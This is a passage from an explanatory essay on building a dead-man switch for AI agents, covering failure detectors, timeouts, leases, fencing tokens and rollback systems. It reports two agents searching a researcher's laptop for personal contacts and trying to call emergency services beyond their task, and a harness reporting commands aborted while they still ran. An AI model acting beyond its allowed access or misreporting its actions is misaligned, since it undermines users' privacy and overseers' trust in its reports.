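This approach is attractive because one detector can support several responses. In Hayashibara and colleagues' example, a program that distributes jobs stops sending new ones to a silent worker at a low level of φ, gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others at a higher level, and removes the worker at a still higher level. A dead-man switch could similarly halt the environment early and roll it back only when the evidence is stronger.

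The detector also waits longer before it flags a suspected failure when the network becomes slow or unreliable, according to Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, a guide to one current implementation. Apache Pekko, another widely available toolkit, uses the same formula in its *PhiAccrualFailureDetector*. The drawback for a switch is that detection slows down after network problems, which may be when the agent is most likely to be in trouble.

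The bell curve also describes lost heartbeats badly. If the firm's recent sample contains no losses, a single missing heartbeat pushes φ to about 23 after 10 seconds. This implies that a live agent would be silent for that long once in 10²³ intervals, although the network loses one heartbeat in a hundred. In Hayashibara and colleagues' data, mistakes became much less frequent as the threshold rose from 8 to 12, because single losses stopped causing suspicions, but detection time increased sharply beyond 10 or 11. A designer should therefore choose the threshold by testing it on recorded heartbeats, because the formula's probability isn't reliable in this range.

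### How likely a silent agent is to be dead

Hayashibara and colleagues describe a threshold of 3 as giving a 0.1% chance that a suspicion is mistaken, which understates the risk. P(t) is the chance of such a silence if the agent is alive, but setting a switch requires the chance that the agent is dead, given the silence. With 6.3 million heartbeats a year, a 0.1% chance at each one would produce about 6,300 false suspicions. If the agent died four times in the same year, fewer than one suspicion in a thousand would be correct.

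Bayes' rule, which calculates the probability of a cause from its observed effect, gives the right figure:

P(dead | silent) = P(silent | dead) × P(dead) ÷ P(silent)

A dead agent is always silent, so the first term on the right is 1. Over a year, the rule then reduces to the number of deaths divided by the sum of deaths and false silences longer than the timeout.

If the firm's agent dies four times a year and its link has 12 outages a year that last longer than 30 seconds, there is a 25% chance that the agent is dead after 30 seconds of silence (4 ÷ 16). The chance rises to 57% after two minutes (4 ÷ 7) and 80% after ten minutes (4 ÷ 5), because fewer outages last that long. If the agent died only once a year, the chance after 30 seconds would be 8% (1 ÷ 13). Silence is weaker evidence of death when the agent is more reliable, so the firm would have reason to review the timeout after improving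 the agent.

The same rule applies when the missing agent is a person. NDTV (2026) reported an AI researcher's account, posted on 2 October 2026, for which the researcher is the only source. The researcher had been ill and went to bed without telling two AI agents running on a laptop. Over six hours the agents sent more than 60 messages, searched the laptop for the researcher's address and contacts, and tried to reach the emergency services, but they could not make calls. The illness made an emergency more likely than usual, but people go silent every night, so silence at bedtime is very weak evidence of one. A goodnight message would have served the same purpose as the capital V in the Linux watchdog. The researcher reportedly then gave the agents the ability to make calls, which makes the next false trigger more harmful.

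### Requiring any signal or all of them

A second, independent signal can reduce false triggers without a longer timeout. Suppose the firm sends every heartbeat over two network routes, each with 12 outages a year longer than 30 seconds. If those outages lasted a minute on average and the routes failed independently, both would be down together about once in 1,800 years.

However, two routes usually share something, such as the detector's power supply. Suppose one outage a year cuts both. If the switch acts when *any one* route goes silent, the firm gets 23 false triggers a year (12 + 12, less the one counted twice), and only 15% of triggers follow a real death. If *all* routes must be silent, it gets one false trigger a year, and 80% of triggers are correct. Almost all the remaining false triggers come from the shared fault, so a third route with the same power supply would help very little.

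Agreement among detectors can mislead for the same reason. During GitHub's outage, copies of Orchestrator at two sites agreed to act, but a single break had cut both off from the main data centre. Their agreement was good evidence of a lost connection, but not of failed databases.

The best-known dead-man switch that required several signals to agree is Perimeter, a Soviet system for ordering nuclear retaliation after an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most public accounts, the leadership had to activate it in a crisis, sensors had to register nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and communication with the military command had to fail. Accounts differ on how automatic it was, but in most of them officers in a bunker would have made the final decision. Because a false trigger could have started a nuclear war, it made sense to accept a greater risk that the system would fail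 to respond to a real attack.

Requiring every signal to stop also has a drawback: a single signal that continues after the agent is destroyed will keep the switch from triggering. The pedal and handle on the Waterfall train had this weakness.

The rule for combining signals should usually depend on what each signal detects. Two routes carrying the same heartbeat detect the same loss, so it is reasonable to trigger the switch only when both go silent. A heartbeat and a count of finished records detect different losses, so the switch should trigger when either one stops.

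### The firm's decision

The firm can now choose its timeout by comparing costs. Suppose a false trigger costs $300, mostly in an employee's time, and the agent is lost four times a year. Each minute of delay after a real loss costs $100, because an agent that has only lost contact may still be making payments that someone will have to check. The yearly cost of a timeout is then

(false triggers × $300) + (4 losses × minutes of waiting × $100)

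The table's figures for one route are based on the outages in the firm's log, plus the six false triggers from independent losses at 15 seconds. The figures for two routes are based on the assumptions that both routes must be silent to trigger the switch and that shared faults outlast the four timeouts 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.2 times a year, respectively.

| Timeout | False triggers, one route | Yearly cost, one route | False triggers, two routes | Yearly cost, two routes |
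|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 36 | $10,900 | 4 | $1,300 |
| 30 seconds | 12 | $3,800 | 1 | $500 |
| 2 minutes | 3 | $1,700 | 0.5 | $950 |
| 10 minutes | 1 | $4,300 | 0.2 | $4,060 |

The cheapest timeout is two minutes with one route and 30 seconds with two. Adding the second route and shortening the timeout cuts the yearly cost from $1,700 to $500, so the firm does both. This result depends on the invented costs, and a firm whose false triggers were much more expensive would wait longer. With two routes and false triggers at $1,000 each, two minutes would cost slightly more than 30 seconds ($1,300 against $1,200), but at $2,000 each it would cost less ($1,800 against $2,200).

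If the agent hangs, the shorter timeout puts 63 staff changes at risk, 60 from the unconfirmed batch and 3 from the wait, compared with 120 under the original ten-minute timeout. An agent that has lost contact but is still running can make at most one payment before the switch acts, down from five. A lease could stop even that payment if it expired in time.

The separate check on payments needs a longer timeout than 30 seconds. The firm allows six minutes, enough for three payments to go missing.

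A second route doesn't help if the agent itself stalls. In HearthNet, a call to a language model typically took 1 to 5 seconds, depending on how busy the provider was. If the firm's agent relies on a similar service to convert records, a delay of more than 30 seconds would stop the count of finished records and set off the switch while the agent was still running. The firm should add these delays to its outage log and recalculate the timeout if they are common.

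## Choosing a safe state and stopping what the agent left running

When the timeout expires, the switch has to leave the environment in a state that can last until someone repairs the damage. It can stop everything, pause the work, keep some of it running at reduced capacity, or hand control to someone else.

Stopping can be the wrong choice, even for a train. If the driver of a burning train collapses in a tunnel, an automatic emergency brake traps the passengers there as the tunnel fills with smoke. They may be safer if the train keeps moving until it is outside. A simple dead-man pedal would still apply the brake in the tunnel, because it detects only whether the driver's foot is pressing it.

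A drone that has lost its radio link can't just cut its motors, because it would fall on whatever is below. It can hover, which gives the link time to return but drains the battery. It can land where it is, but it might be over a motorway or a lake. It can fly back to its launch point if it has a position fix and enough height to clear the obstacles on the way. A reasonable programme is to hover briefly, then fly home, and land early if the battery runs low. However, an attacker who jams the radio can exploit such predictable behaviour.

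Handing over control works only if the recipient is ready and the original has stopped. GitHub's automatic transfer to its West Coast servers in 2018 did not meet both conditions, because the East Coast servers still held changes that the West Coast servers lacked.

Software for AI agents offers a similar choice between holding and stopping. Restate is a program that records each completed step of an agent's work in a journal. According to the company's own description, *A remote control for your agents* (2026), an operator can pause an agent during database maintenance and later resume it where it stopped. Cancelling is final, but the agent's code first receives a signal so that it can clean up or run compensating actions. A dead-man switch can't rely on that clean-up, because a crashed or frozen agent won't respond to the signal. The journal is more useful, since a replacement agent can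 continue from it.

One switch can also put different parts of the environment into different states. In the invented example, the firm makes the unfinished batch of up to 1,200 records read-only, lets the sales staff keep working on everything else, and hands urgent supplier payments to an employee. If the staff's changes are spread evenly over the 144,000 records, about 1 in 120 falls in the frozen batch. At six changes a minute, the freeze blocks about one change every 20 minutes, while freezing the whole database would block all 120.

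### Halting at once and rolling back later

A mistaken halt usually does less harm than a mistaken rollback. This is the main argument for a staged response, in which the switch halts the environment automatically but rolls it back only later, perhaps with a person's approval.

Waiting also gives better evidence of whether the agent is lost. With the firm's two network routes, the chance that it is lost rises from 80% after 30 seconds of silence to 89% after two minutes and 95% after ten. A person can also use the time to check what the detector can't, such as whether a colleague took the agent down for maintenance or whether the damage began before the restore point.

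The argument against waiting is that damage spreads while people decide. Other programs may read half-converted records and copy the errors into invoices, reports and backups. People also base new work on the state that the switch is about to undo. If the firm could roll back only by restoring the whole database, each hour spent deciding would put another 360 staff changes at risk. And a rollback that needs approval, like a kill switch, fails if nobody acts.

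Whether to roll back automatically or wait for approval depends on which would waste more time, the wait or a mistaken rollback. Suppose the firm's agent is destroyed at night and the employee who must approve the rollback arrives eight hours later. The wait delays the conversion of 57,600 records. A mistaken rollback undoes at most 1,200, which the agent can convert again in ten minutes. The firm therefore has the switch save the current state and then roll back the records automatically. Waiting ten minutes for better evidence wouldn't help either, because it would delay recovery from every real loss by as much time as a mistaken rollback could waste.

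Payments are different. A mistaken request for a refund annoys a supplier and may delay an order, so an employee decides about those.

### Work that outlives the agent

Halting an agent doesn't necessarily halt its work, because other programs may still be carrying out its instructions.

| What remains | How it can still change the environment | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Queued requests | A server works through instructions that the agent sent earlier | Freezing the queue, or refusing late requests |
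| Child processes | A command that the agent started keeps running | Ending the whole group of processes |
| Sub-agents | Helpers continue their tasks and may start helpers of their own | Making their permissions expire with the agent's |
| Scheduled jobs | A timer starts the agent's script at midnight | Having each job check that the agent's run is still current |
| Live credentials | Any program with a copy of a key can keep using it | Revoking the key, or issuing keys that soon expire |

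Revoking a credential may not take effect immediately. Some services check only its signature and expiry date, so they keep accepting it until it expires.

Child processes are a particular problem for AI agents because a language model acts through a *harness*, the program that runs the commands the model outputs. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, tested what happens when someone interrupts such a command. The harness started a 30-second command and received a Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard instruction to stop a program, 4 seconds later. It immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but in all three runs the command finished and took effect. The harness waited for the command to finish, then exited with a success code.

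A time limit was no more reliable. In one run, the harness reported that a command had timed out after 3 seconds, but the command finished anyway and held up the agent for 45 seconds.

Killing the harness outright worked better. The command stopped with it in all three runs, and when the session resumed, the model received a note that the outcome was unknown and needed checking. That is a much better message than "aborted", because the harness can't establish more than that. But in 15 of 88 runs of various kinds, processes started by the agent's tools were still running a second after the harness had exited. Joshi didn't measure how long they kept running.

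These figures come from Joshi's own harness, running a single task with no user present to answer questions. It used scripted replies instead of a real model, and nobody else scored the results. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how common the fault is in other products, but they show that a harness can report an abort while a command is still running. If the firm's agent converted records through such a command, the command could convert another 52 in the 26 seconds left after the reported abort. If a switch rolled back the records as soon as it received that report, the command would change them again afterwards.

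The detector should instead use the operating system to check whether the processes have ended. This is easier if the agent and everything it starts run in one container, an isolated compartment that the switch can shut down as a whole. The switch should also handle pending permission requests. Joshi warns that if one stays on the screen after a stop, a late click on "Allow" can still run the step.

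A container can't hold a sub-agent that runs on another company's servers. For that, the firm needs a lease.

### Leases: permissions that run out

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for a different purpose. Workstations on a network kept copies of files from a central server, and a workstation with, for example, a 10-second lease could use its copy for that long without checking whether the file had changed. When someone wanted to change a file, the server first asked every leaseholder for approval. If one was unreachable, the server waited for its lease to expire and then made the change. This worked whether the holder had crashed or only lost its connection, because the expired lease no longer allowed it to use its copy without checking.

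The holder must treat its lease as slightly shorter than the server does, because the lease takes time to arrive and the two clocks may disagree:

holder's term = server's term − message time − clock allowance

If the result is negative, the holder has no usable lease. A fast server clock or a slow holder clock is dangerous because the server may allow a change while the holder is still relying on its lease. The opposite errors only end the holder's rights early. The server must also honour its leases after a crash. If it has lost its records, it can do this by waiting for the longest term it might have granted.

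Short leases limit the wait after a failure but need more frequent renewals. In Gray and Cheriton's calculations for a single workstation, a 10-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies up to date by 90% compared with checking every time. The server's total traffic was then only 4.5% higher than with a lease that never expired, so longer leases would have saved little more. Renewals add even less traffic for the firm, because the agent can include them in the heartbeats it already sends.

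The firm sets the lease at 30 seconds to match its timeout, and the detector renews it whenever a heartbeat postpones the switch. It allows 1 second for clock error and 10 seconds for requests that the agent sent just before its lease ended. The rollback must therefore wait

30 + 1 + 10 = 41 seconds

after the last renewal. If the switch rolled back at 30 seconds, as many as 22 converted records could still arrive afterwards (two a second for 11 seconds). At the $100 a minute assumed earlier, the extra 11 seconds cost about $73 a year over four losses.

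An agent that has lost contact but is still running makes a payment every 120 seconds, so it has roughly a one-in-four chance of making another before its lease ends. It can't make more than one if the bank itself refuses expired credentials, even when the detector can't reach the bank. If only the agent checks the expiry, a hijacked agent can ignore it.

### The process that wakes up too late

The 41 seconds are enough only if no request takes longer than expected. Software can't count on this, as Kleppmann (2016) explains, because a program may freeze at any point while its computer clears unused memory, waits for a slow disk or runs other programs. Such pauses have occasionally lasted several minutes. Checking the lease immediately before each write doesn't help, because the program can freeze between the check and the write.

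In the firm, the fault could unfold like this:

| Seconds since the last renewal | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Run 33 of the agent renews its lease for 30 seconds |
| 28 | Run 33 checks its lease, finds 2 seconds left and prepares to write a record, but its computer freezes |
| 30 | The lease expires and the switch declares the run lost |
| 41 | The switch rolls back the unfinished batch |
| 50 | Run 34 starts and converts the same record |
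| 80 | A salesperson corrects the customer's address |
| 95 | Run 33 wakes up and sends the write it had prepared |

If the database accepts the write, the old address returns and nobody sees an error message. A slow network can have the same effect without any pause. Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages by about 90 seconds. The firm would have to wait 121 seconds to allow for that, and the next delay might be longer.

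Fencing solves the problem without relying on time. Each lease comes with a *fencing token*, a number higher than any issued before, which the program attaches to every write. The storage system records the highest number it has processed and rejects any write with a lower one. The firm's run numbers can serve as tokens. Once the database has processed a write from run 34, it rejects the late write from run 33, however long the pause.

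However, if run 33 resumed at 45 seconds, the database would still accept its write, because nothing numbered 34 would have been processed yet. The switch should therefore take its own number and register it with the database before rolling anything back. Here, the switch would take 34 and the replacement run 35.

The tokens must increase, because a random token, such as the one in NETCONF's "persist" option, can identify a change but can't show which of two changes is newer. Kleppmann made the same objection to Redlock, a method of sharing locks among several Redis databases, whose random values can't serve as fencing tokens. Redlock's designer published a rebuttal, and Kleppmann granted that it made some good points but stood by his conclusion. Fencing tokens are now established practice. The documentation of etcd, a program that coordinates groups of servers, includes a small demonstration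 of the expired-lease problem and this solution, and Hazelcast supplies a token with its "fenced" locks.

In both products, the storage system still has to check the token. The firm can add that check to its own database but probably not to its bank, even though duplicate payments are the costlier mistake. The 41-second wait is therefore still useful after the database starts checking tokens. It gives a payment sent at the last moment time to appear in the bank's list, which the replacement agent checks before it pays anyone. A payment that takes longer to appear could still go out twice.

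A late write of this kind caused a major outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how several copies of a program updated the internet addresses of DynamoDB, one of the company's databases. Each copy checked only once, before it began, that its plan was newer than the one in force. Unusually long delays made one copy's check out of date by the time it wrote, and it replaced a newer plan with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which removed every address for the database in the affected region. Engineers had to repair the damage by hand. Comparing the plans' ages at the moment of each write, as fencing does, would have prevented the overwrite.

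### Cutting the power

If the storage system can't check tokens, the switch can physically prevent the old agent from writing. Groups of servers that share a disk often do this by cutting the power to a failed member, a method called STONITH ("shoot the other node in the head"). A working server sends the instruction to a remotely controlled power socket or to a small management computer inside the failed machine. It takes over the disk only after receiving confirmation that the power is off. Cutting the power erases the failed machine's memory, so a frozen process can't resume and write later.

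Without this confirmation, the survivor has to treat the other server as still running and leave the disk alone, so a fault in the power control can leave both servers idle. This is quite likely if the management computer shares a power supply with the server it controls. Two healthy servers can also lose contact and try to turn each other off. Clusters usually reduce this risk by letting a server act only if it belongs to a majority.

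Cutting the power also erases whatever was in memory, including evidence of what went wrong. It doesn't recall requests that have already left the machine or stop sub-agents running on other machines. The firm would still need to wait 10 seconds for requests already sent to finish, and if it rents its servers, it would have to trust the provider's confirmation that the machine is off.

### Failsafes that enlarged an outage

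A safe state that works for one failed component can be wrong when many appear to fail together. On 4 October 2021, Facebook disappeared from the internet for about six hours. Engadget's *Facebook explains how its October 4th outage started* traces the fault to a maintenance command meant to assess the company's backbone, the network connecting its facilities. The command disconnected the backbone instead, and a bug kept an auditing tool from blocking it.

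A failsafe then made matters worse. Facebook's smaller sites held its name servers, which translate web names into computer addresses. According to Facebook (2021), a name server that couldn't reach the data centres stopped advertising its route to the rest of the internet, because the failure suggested a bad connection. This is sensible when one site has a problem, since users can get answers from another. But with the backbone down, every site failed the check and withdrew its routes. The name servers became unreachable, so the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook's servers.

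The withdrawal gave engineers a second failure to deal with, although it didn't start the outage and keeping the name servers online would not have reconnected the data centres. Richard (2022), an engineer at Facebook's parent company, notes in the talk *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* that the underlying fault also affected the company's internal tools. Facebook had never rehearsed the loss of its whole backbone, and its security measures slowed the recovery.

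The AWS outage had a similar effect on leases. A management program held a lease on each physical server that hosted customers' virtual machines and checked every server every few minutes. These checks relied on DynamoDB. When the database became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, the checks failed, and over the next two and a half hours the leases began to expire even though the servers were fine.

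The safe state was well chosen, because virtual machines that were already running kept running and a server without a lease only lost the ability to accept new ones. But when DynamoDB returned at 2:25 a.m., the management program tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management computers, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the database had recovered.

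Such a queue can get stuck. Suppose the firm later runs 600 agents, all of which lose their leases when the lease server fails. When the server returns, it can grant ten leases a second, but each agent gives up after 30 seconds and sends a new request. The server grants 300 leases in the first 30 seconds. It then spends the next 30 seconds processing the other 300 requests, which have already expired, while their replacements wait behind them. By the time the server reaches the replacements, they have expired too. The server stays busy, but half the agents never get a lease. If it discarded expired requests instead, all 600 agents would have leases after about a minute.

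Health checks caused further trouble at AWS that morning. New machines entered service before their network settings had arrived, so the checks failed intermittently, and automatic failover removed working capacity from load balancers. Engineers turned the failover off at 9:36 a.m. AWS has since promised to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove after failed checks.

A dead-man switch could use a similar limit. With 600 agents that each die four times a year, the firm should expect six or seven losses a day. If 30 agents went silent within the same minute, a fault in the detector or the lease server would be far more likely than 30 separate deaths. The switch should still halt all 30, but the rollbacks should wait for a person.

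## Restoring the environment from a saved state

Once the switch has stopped the agent and everything the agent started, it can return the environment to an earlier state in one of three main ways. The choice largely determines how much of other people's work the rollback destroys.

A *snapshot* is a copy of the whole environment at one moment. The switch can restore it without a record of what the agent did, but this erases everything anyone has done since. A *log* keeps the old value of each item the agent changes, so the switch can write the old values back. A *transaction* is a group of changes that stays provisional until the agent commits it. If the agent disappears first, the system discards the whole group.

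| Method | Cost while the agent works | Cost of a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Time and storage for every copy | Erases everyone's changes since the copy |
| Log | An extra write for every change | Takes longer the more the agent changed, and misses anything that bypassed the log |
| Transaction | Other people may have to wait for items the agent has changed | Very little, but it works only before the commit |

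Snapshots can be slow. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) timed two existing sandboxes (isolated environments in which AI agents run commands) that copy the state of a whole virtual machine. One took 0.84 seconds to save a snapshot and 0.64 seconds to restore one, and the other took 1.07 and 0.42 seconds. Most of that copying was unnecessary, because an average step changed only 12% of the memory and about 0.005% of the files. A *copy-on-write* system avoids the unnecessary copying by leaving the old version in place and storing only the differences.

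A switch that restores the environment from a log must undo the most recent change first. If the agent changes a price from $10 to $12 and then to $15, the log holds the previous values, $10 and then $12. The switch must restore $12 and then $10, since the opposite order would leave the price at $12.

### What a database does when its client disappears

The most common automatic rollback on the loss of an agent happens inside databases. Suppose a program moving $500 between two accounts opens a transaction, subtracts the money from the first account and crashes before adding it to the second. The database detects that the connection has closed, releases the transaction's locks and discards its unfinished changes, which restores the $500 to the first account. In most databases, other users never see the reduced balance.

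Some databases undo a transaction by copying the old values back from a log. PostgreSQL instead leaves the old version of each row in place and writes the new one beside it. To discard a transaction, it marks the transaction as aborted, and queries then ignore the new versions.

The database uses the open connection as the sign of life. When a program crashes, its operating system closes the connection, and the database usually detects this at once. If the whole machine loses power, the transaction can hold its locks until the slow keepalive check described earlier closes the connection. PostgreSQL can end a session left idle during a transaction, but an administrator has to turn that limit on.

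A client can also fail just after it requests a commit. The database may have made the changes permanent even though the confirmation never arrived, so a replacement client has to check whether the commit succeeded before it repeats the work.

Another danger is that other software commits a dead agent's unfinished work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) scanned the records of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the program that coordinated the agents, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A harness that committed a transaction whenever it had a final answer would have made half-finished work permanent, so the commit should depend on checks of the work itself.

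The firm in the invented example could get rollback without further design by putting each ten-minute batch into one transaction. The database would lock each record as the agent converted it and keep it locked until the batch was complete. On average 600 of the 144,000 records would be locked, so only about 30 of the sales staff's 7,200 changes over the whole job would have to wait, none for much more than ten minutes.

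Committing all the records together would hide the agent's progress from the detector, which counts only committed records in the database. The switch would then fire after 30 seconds even if the agent was healthy. The agent could report its progress over a second connection, but then the detector would again depend on the agent's own count. The firm therefore commits each record separately and keeps a log of the old values.

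### Snapshots of several systems have to agree

If the environment consists of several systems, snapshots taken at slightly different times can contradict one another. Suppose the firm's head office and its warehouse keep separate ledgers, and head office sends the warehouse $2,000. The switch last saved the warehouse's ledger just before the payment arrived, and head office's ledger just after the payment left. If the switch restores both, head office has a record of sending $2,000 but the warehouse has no record of receiving it, so the money is missing from the books. If the timing is reversed, the warehouse has a record of a payment that head office has no record of sending, and head office may send it again.

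Pausing both systems during the copy would prevent this. Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, showed how to do it without a pause, provided that messages arrive in the order in which they were sent and none get lost. With two ledgers, the method has three steps:

1. Head office records its balance and immediately sends the warehouse a special message, called a marker, before it sends any further payments.
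2. When the marker arrives, the warehouse records its own balance and sends a marker back before any further payments.
3. Head office adds to the snapshot every payment that arrives from the warehouse after step 1 and before the returning marker.

Any payment that head office sent before step 1 is ahead of the marker, so it reaches the warehouse before the warehouse records its balance and appears in both ledgers, while any later payment is behind the marker and appears in neither. The third step records payments travelling from the warehouse to head office. If head office records $10,000, the warehouse records $5,000 and a $2,000 payment is on its way to head office, the snapshot contains all $17,000. A restore has to deliver that payment again, or the $2,000 will be lost.

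The saved state may never have existed at any single moment, since the two balances come from different times. But the systems could have passed through it, which is enough to restart from. The main practical limit is that every system has to take part, and the firm can't make its bank do so.

AI agents have the same problem on a smaller scale, because an agent's memory describes the files it has been working on. If a restore brings back the files but not the memory, the agent remembers edits that no longer exist. Restoring the memory but not the files also causes problems. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that normally restores both. When the system restored only the memory, the agent completed 43.9% of its tasks, compared with 62.2% for an agent that never rolled back.

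### Rollback systems for AI agents

Researchers have built several rollback systems for AI agents in the past two years. Most help a running agent correct its mistakes. A dead-man switch can use such a system only if something other than the agent can start the rollback.

Each time the model makes a decision, AgentRewind saves the agent's context (the text the model works from) and its workspace files together as a checkpoint. If the agent judges that it is stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a summary of what it has learned. The system then restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the summary to the context.

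In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tests, an agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue a set of image files, six of them deliberately malformed. It ran the catalogue tool with the wrong setting, and the tool overwrote the six files with valid ones. An agent that carried on made new malformed files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that started over got the files back but lost its repairs, and failed in all 26 attempts. An agent using AgentRewind returned to the moment before it ran the tool, kept its repairs and passed every check.

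On the researchers' own benchmark of 82 tasks, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. After each failed submission, this benchmark provides feedback on which requirement the agent missed, which real work rarely does. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. The agent must survive for AgentRewind to work, because the agent itself decides to rewind, picks the checkpoint and writes the summary.

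Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, let the agent request a rollback, but a separate call to the same model reviews the request and may refuse it. Reviews also take place after a set number of steps, normally between four and eight, and sooner if the last review found signs of trouble. If the reviewer approves a rollback, the system looks for the latest checkpoint from which the agent can avoid the failure, to keep as much good work as possible.

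The lesson of the failed attempt goes into a memory outside the checkpoint, where the restore can't erase it. This memory holds the goal, facts about the environment, the history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. It leaves out the agent's current state, because an agent that remembered picking up a key, for example, might try to use it after the rollback had put the key back.

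With the model DeepSeek-V3, the full method solved 76.8% of the tasks in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. It solved 70.5% when it kept the lesson without restoring the state, and 69.4% when it restored the state without keeping the lesson. A plain agent that did neither solved 67.9%, so each part alone added little. Across three benchmarks and three models, the full method beat the best alternative by 3 to 7 percentage points on average, though it lost to a method without rollback in one of the nine combinations.

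The scheduled reviews would not work as a dead-man switch because their timing depends on the number of steps the agent has taken, not on elapsed time. A destroyed agent takes no steps and makes no requests, so no review would take place.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. One of them, the mitigation agent, carries out a repair plan of at most 20 commands. The system records each change on a stack, along with the affected resource's previous state. If the plan fails, a separate undo agent reverses the changes, newest first. The system refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

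The rule for keeping a repair relies on a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a total crash counts as infinitely severe. STRATUS undoes any repair that leaves severity higher than it was at the start. Therefore, no finished plan or sequence of plans leaves the system worse than before. This guarantee assumes that the undo is exact and that nobody else is changing the system at the same time.

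Severity can rise partway through a good plan. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9. An agent destroyed at 18 would leave the service in a worse state than before the plan began. This is a good argument for treating an unfinished plan as a failed one.

With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems. It solved only two when it had a single attempt, and three when it could retry but not undo. This suggests that retries help little if each one starts with the damage left by the last, though the sample is very small. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but in eight of them the artificial fault disappeared when the affected program restarted. Chen and colleagues concede that restarting may not work in reality.

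The mitigation agent has to survive long enough to order the undo. After that, the undo agent works through the stack mechanically, without the mitigation agent's help. If the stack also survives, a dead-man switch could give the order instead.

DeltaBox comes closest to what a dead-man switch needs. It stores files in layers and saves them by freezing the current layer and starting a new one, so a rollback only has to switch layers. To save the agent's memory, it makes a frozen copy of the running process and writes an image to disk as a fallback. It saves the files and memory together, between the agent's actions, so they match.

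In replays of recorded coding tasks, saving took a mean of 10.8 milliseconds, which didn't delay the agent because it was already waiting for its language model. Restoring took 1.9 milliseconds from a frozen copy, or 9.3 from the disk image. Saving and restoring added 1% to 2% to the running time, but accounted for more than 40% of the running time in the two existing sandboxes.

A controller outside the sandbox triggers the restore, and a helper inside discards the current agent and restores the saved state, so the agent doesn't have to survive. The helper must survive, however, and it runs in the same virtual machine as the agent. If the whole machine failed, the helper and the frozen copies would be lost too, and at best the images on disk would remain.

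| System | What it restores | What starts the rollback | Must the agent survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | Context and workspace files | The agent | Yes |
| Rollback-Induced Reflection (Yu and colleagues) | Context and task environment | A review, after a request or a number of steps | Yes |
| STRATUS | Cloud resources on its stack | The mitigation agent | Yes, until it has ordered the undo |
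| DeltaBox | Files and process memory in a sandbox | An outside controller | No |

All four sets of results come from benchmarks. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on reliability, found only one study of AI agent applications in production. None of the four teams tested what happens when the agent is destroyed without warning.

### What an outside controller would need

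The first requirement is a timer-based trigger. DeltaBox's controller restores a checkpoint when a search program is about to try another path, and has no heartbeat to monitor. The firm could connect its existing detector to such a controller, but anyone able to crash the agent could then cause a rollback at will.

The controller also has to reach whatever the agent changed. DeltaBox restores only what is inside the sandbox, so it could recover all of the agent's working files but none of the firm's customer records, which are in a database outside the sandbox. To restore those records, the firm needs the log, which has to be stored where losing the agent can't damage it.

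The controller can't consult a destroyed agent, so it needs a fixed rule for choosing the restore point. The last state that passed its checks is a sensible default, but the damage may have begun earlier. Wang and colleagues traced the fault to its origin in 95 failed agent runs. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run. In the firm's 20-hour job, that gap would be more than 13 hours, or about 80 confirmed batches. Most of the runs were short question-answering tasks, so the proportions may not apply to the firm's job, but it seems prudent to keep the log for the whole job instead of deleting it after each batch.

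The restored agent needs a new identity. In DeltaBox, it resumes at the instruction after the checkpoint, without any indication that it was restored. For the firm, that would revive the lost run with no memory of the payments made since the checkpoint, which its strict rule about runs is meant to prevent. The firm should therefore restore only the records and start a new run.

Finally, information about the failure has to survive the rollback. Suppose a malformed record crashes the agent every time the agent tries to convert it. The switch undoes the batch, and the replacement starts it again, reaches the same record and crashes. If the record is near the end of the batch, this could happen more than 130 times a day without the job advancing. In Yu and colleagues' method, a model draws a lesson from the abandoned attempt, but it can do so only if the attempt leaves a trace. The firm's agent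 therefore writes each record's number to a separate file before converting the record, and the rollback doesn't touch that file. If two runs crash on the same record, the controller sets it aside for an employee.

Restoring a saved state often doesn't by itself remove the cause of a failure. In Wang and colleagues' sample, returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These figures are rough, because a language model made the judgments and humans didn't check each one.

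The controller also shouldn't rely on the replacement agent to deal with the changes that remain. In *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark that runs the same tasks with and without a fault, agents recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the cases where they had completed the fault-free version. Undoing the changes by a fixed procedure first leaves the replacement with less to work out.

### The loss of other people's work

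A snapshot usually covers a whole server, and the firm's server also holds its orders, stock and invoices. Suppose that people make 200 changes a minute to all of these together, including the sales staff's six changes to customer records. The firm takes a snapshot every ten minutes, and the rollback starts 41 seconds after the loss. On average the latest snapshot is five minutes old when the agent is lost, and at worst it is ten. Restoring the server therefore erases

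(5 minutes + 41 seconds) × 200 a minute ≈ 1,140 changes on average

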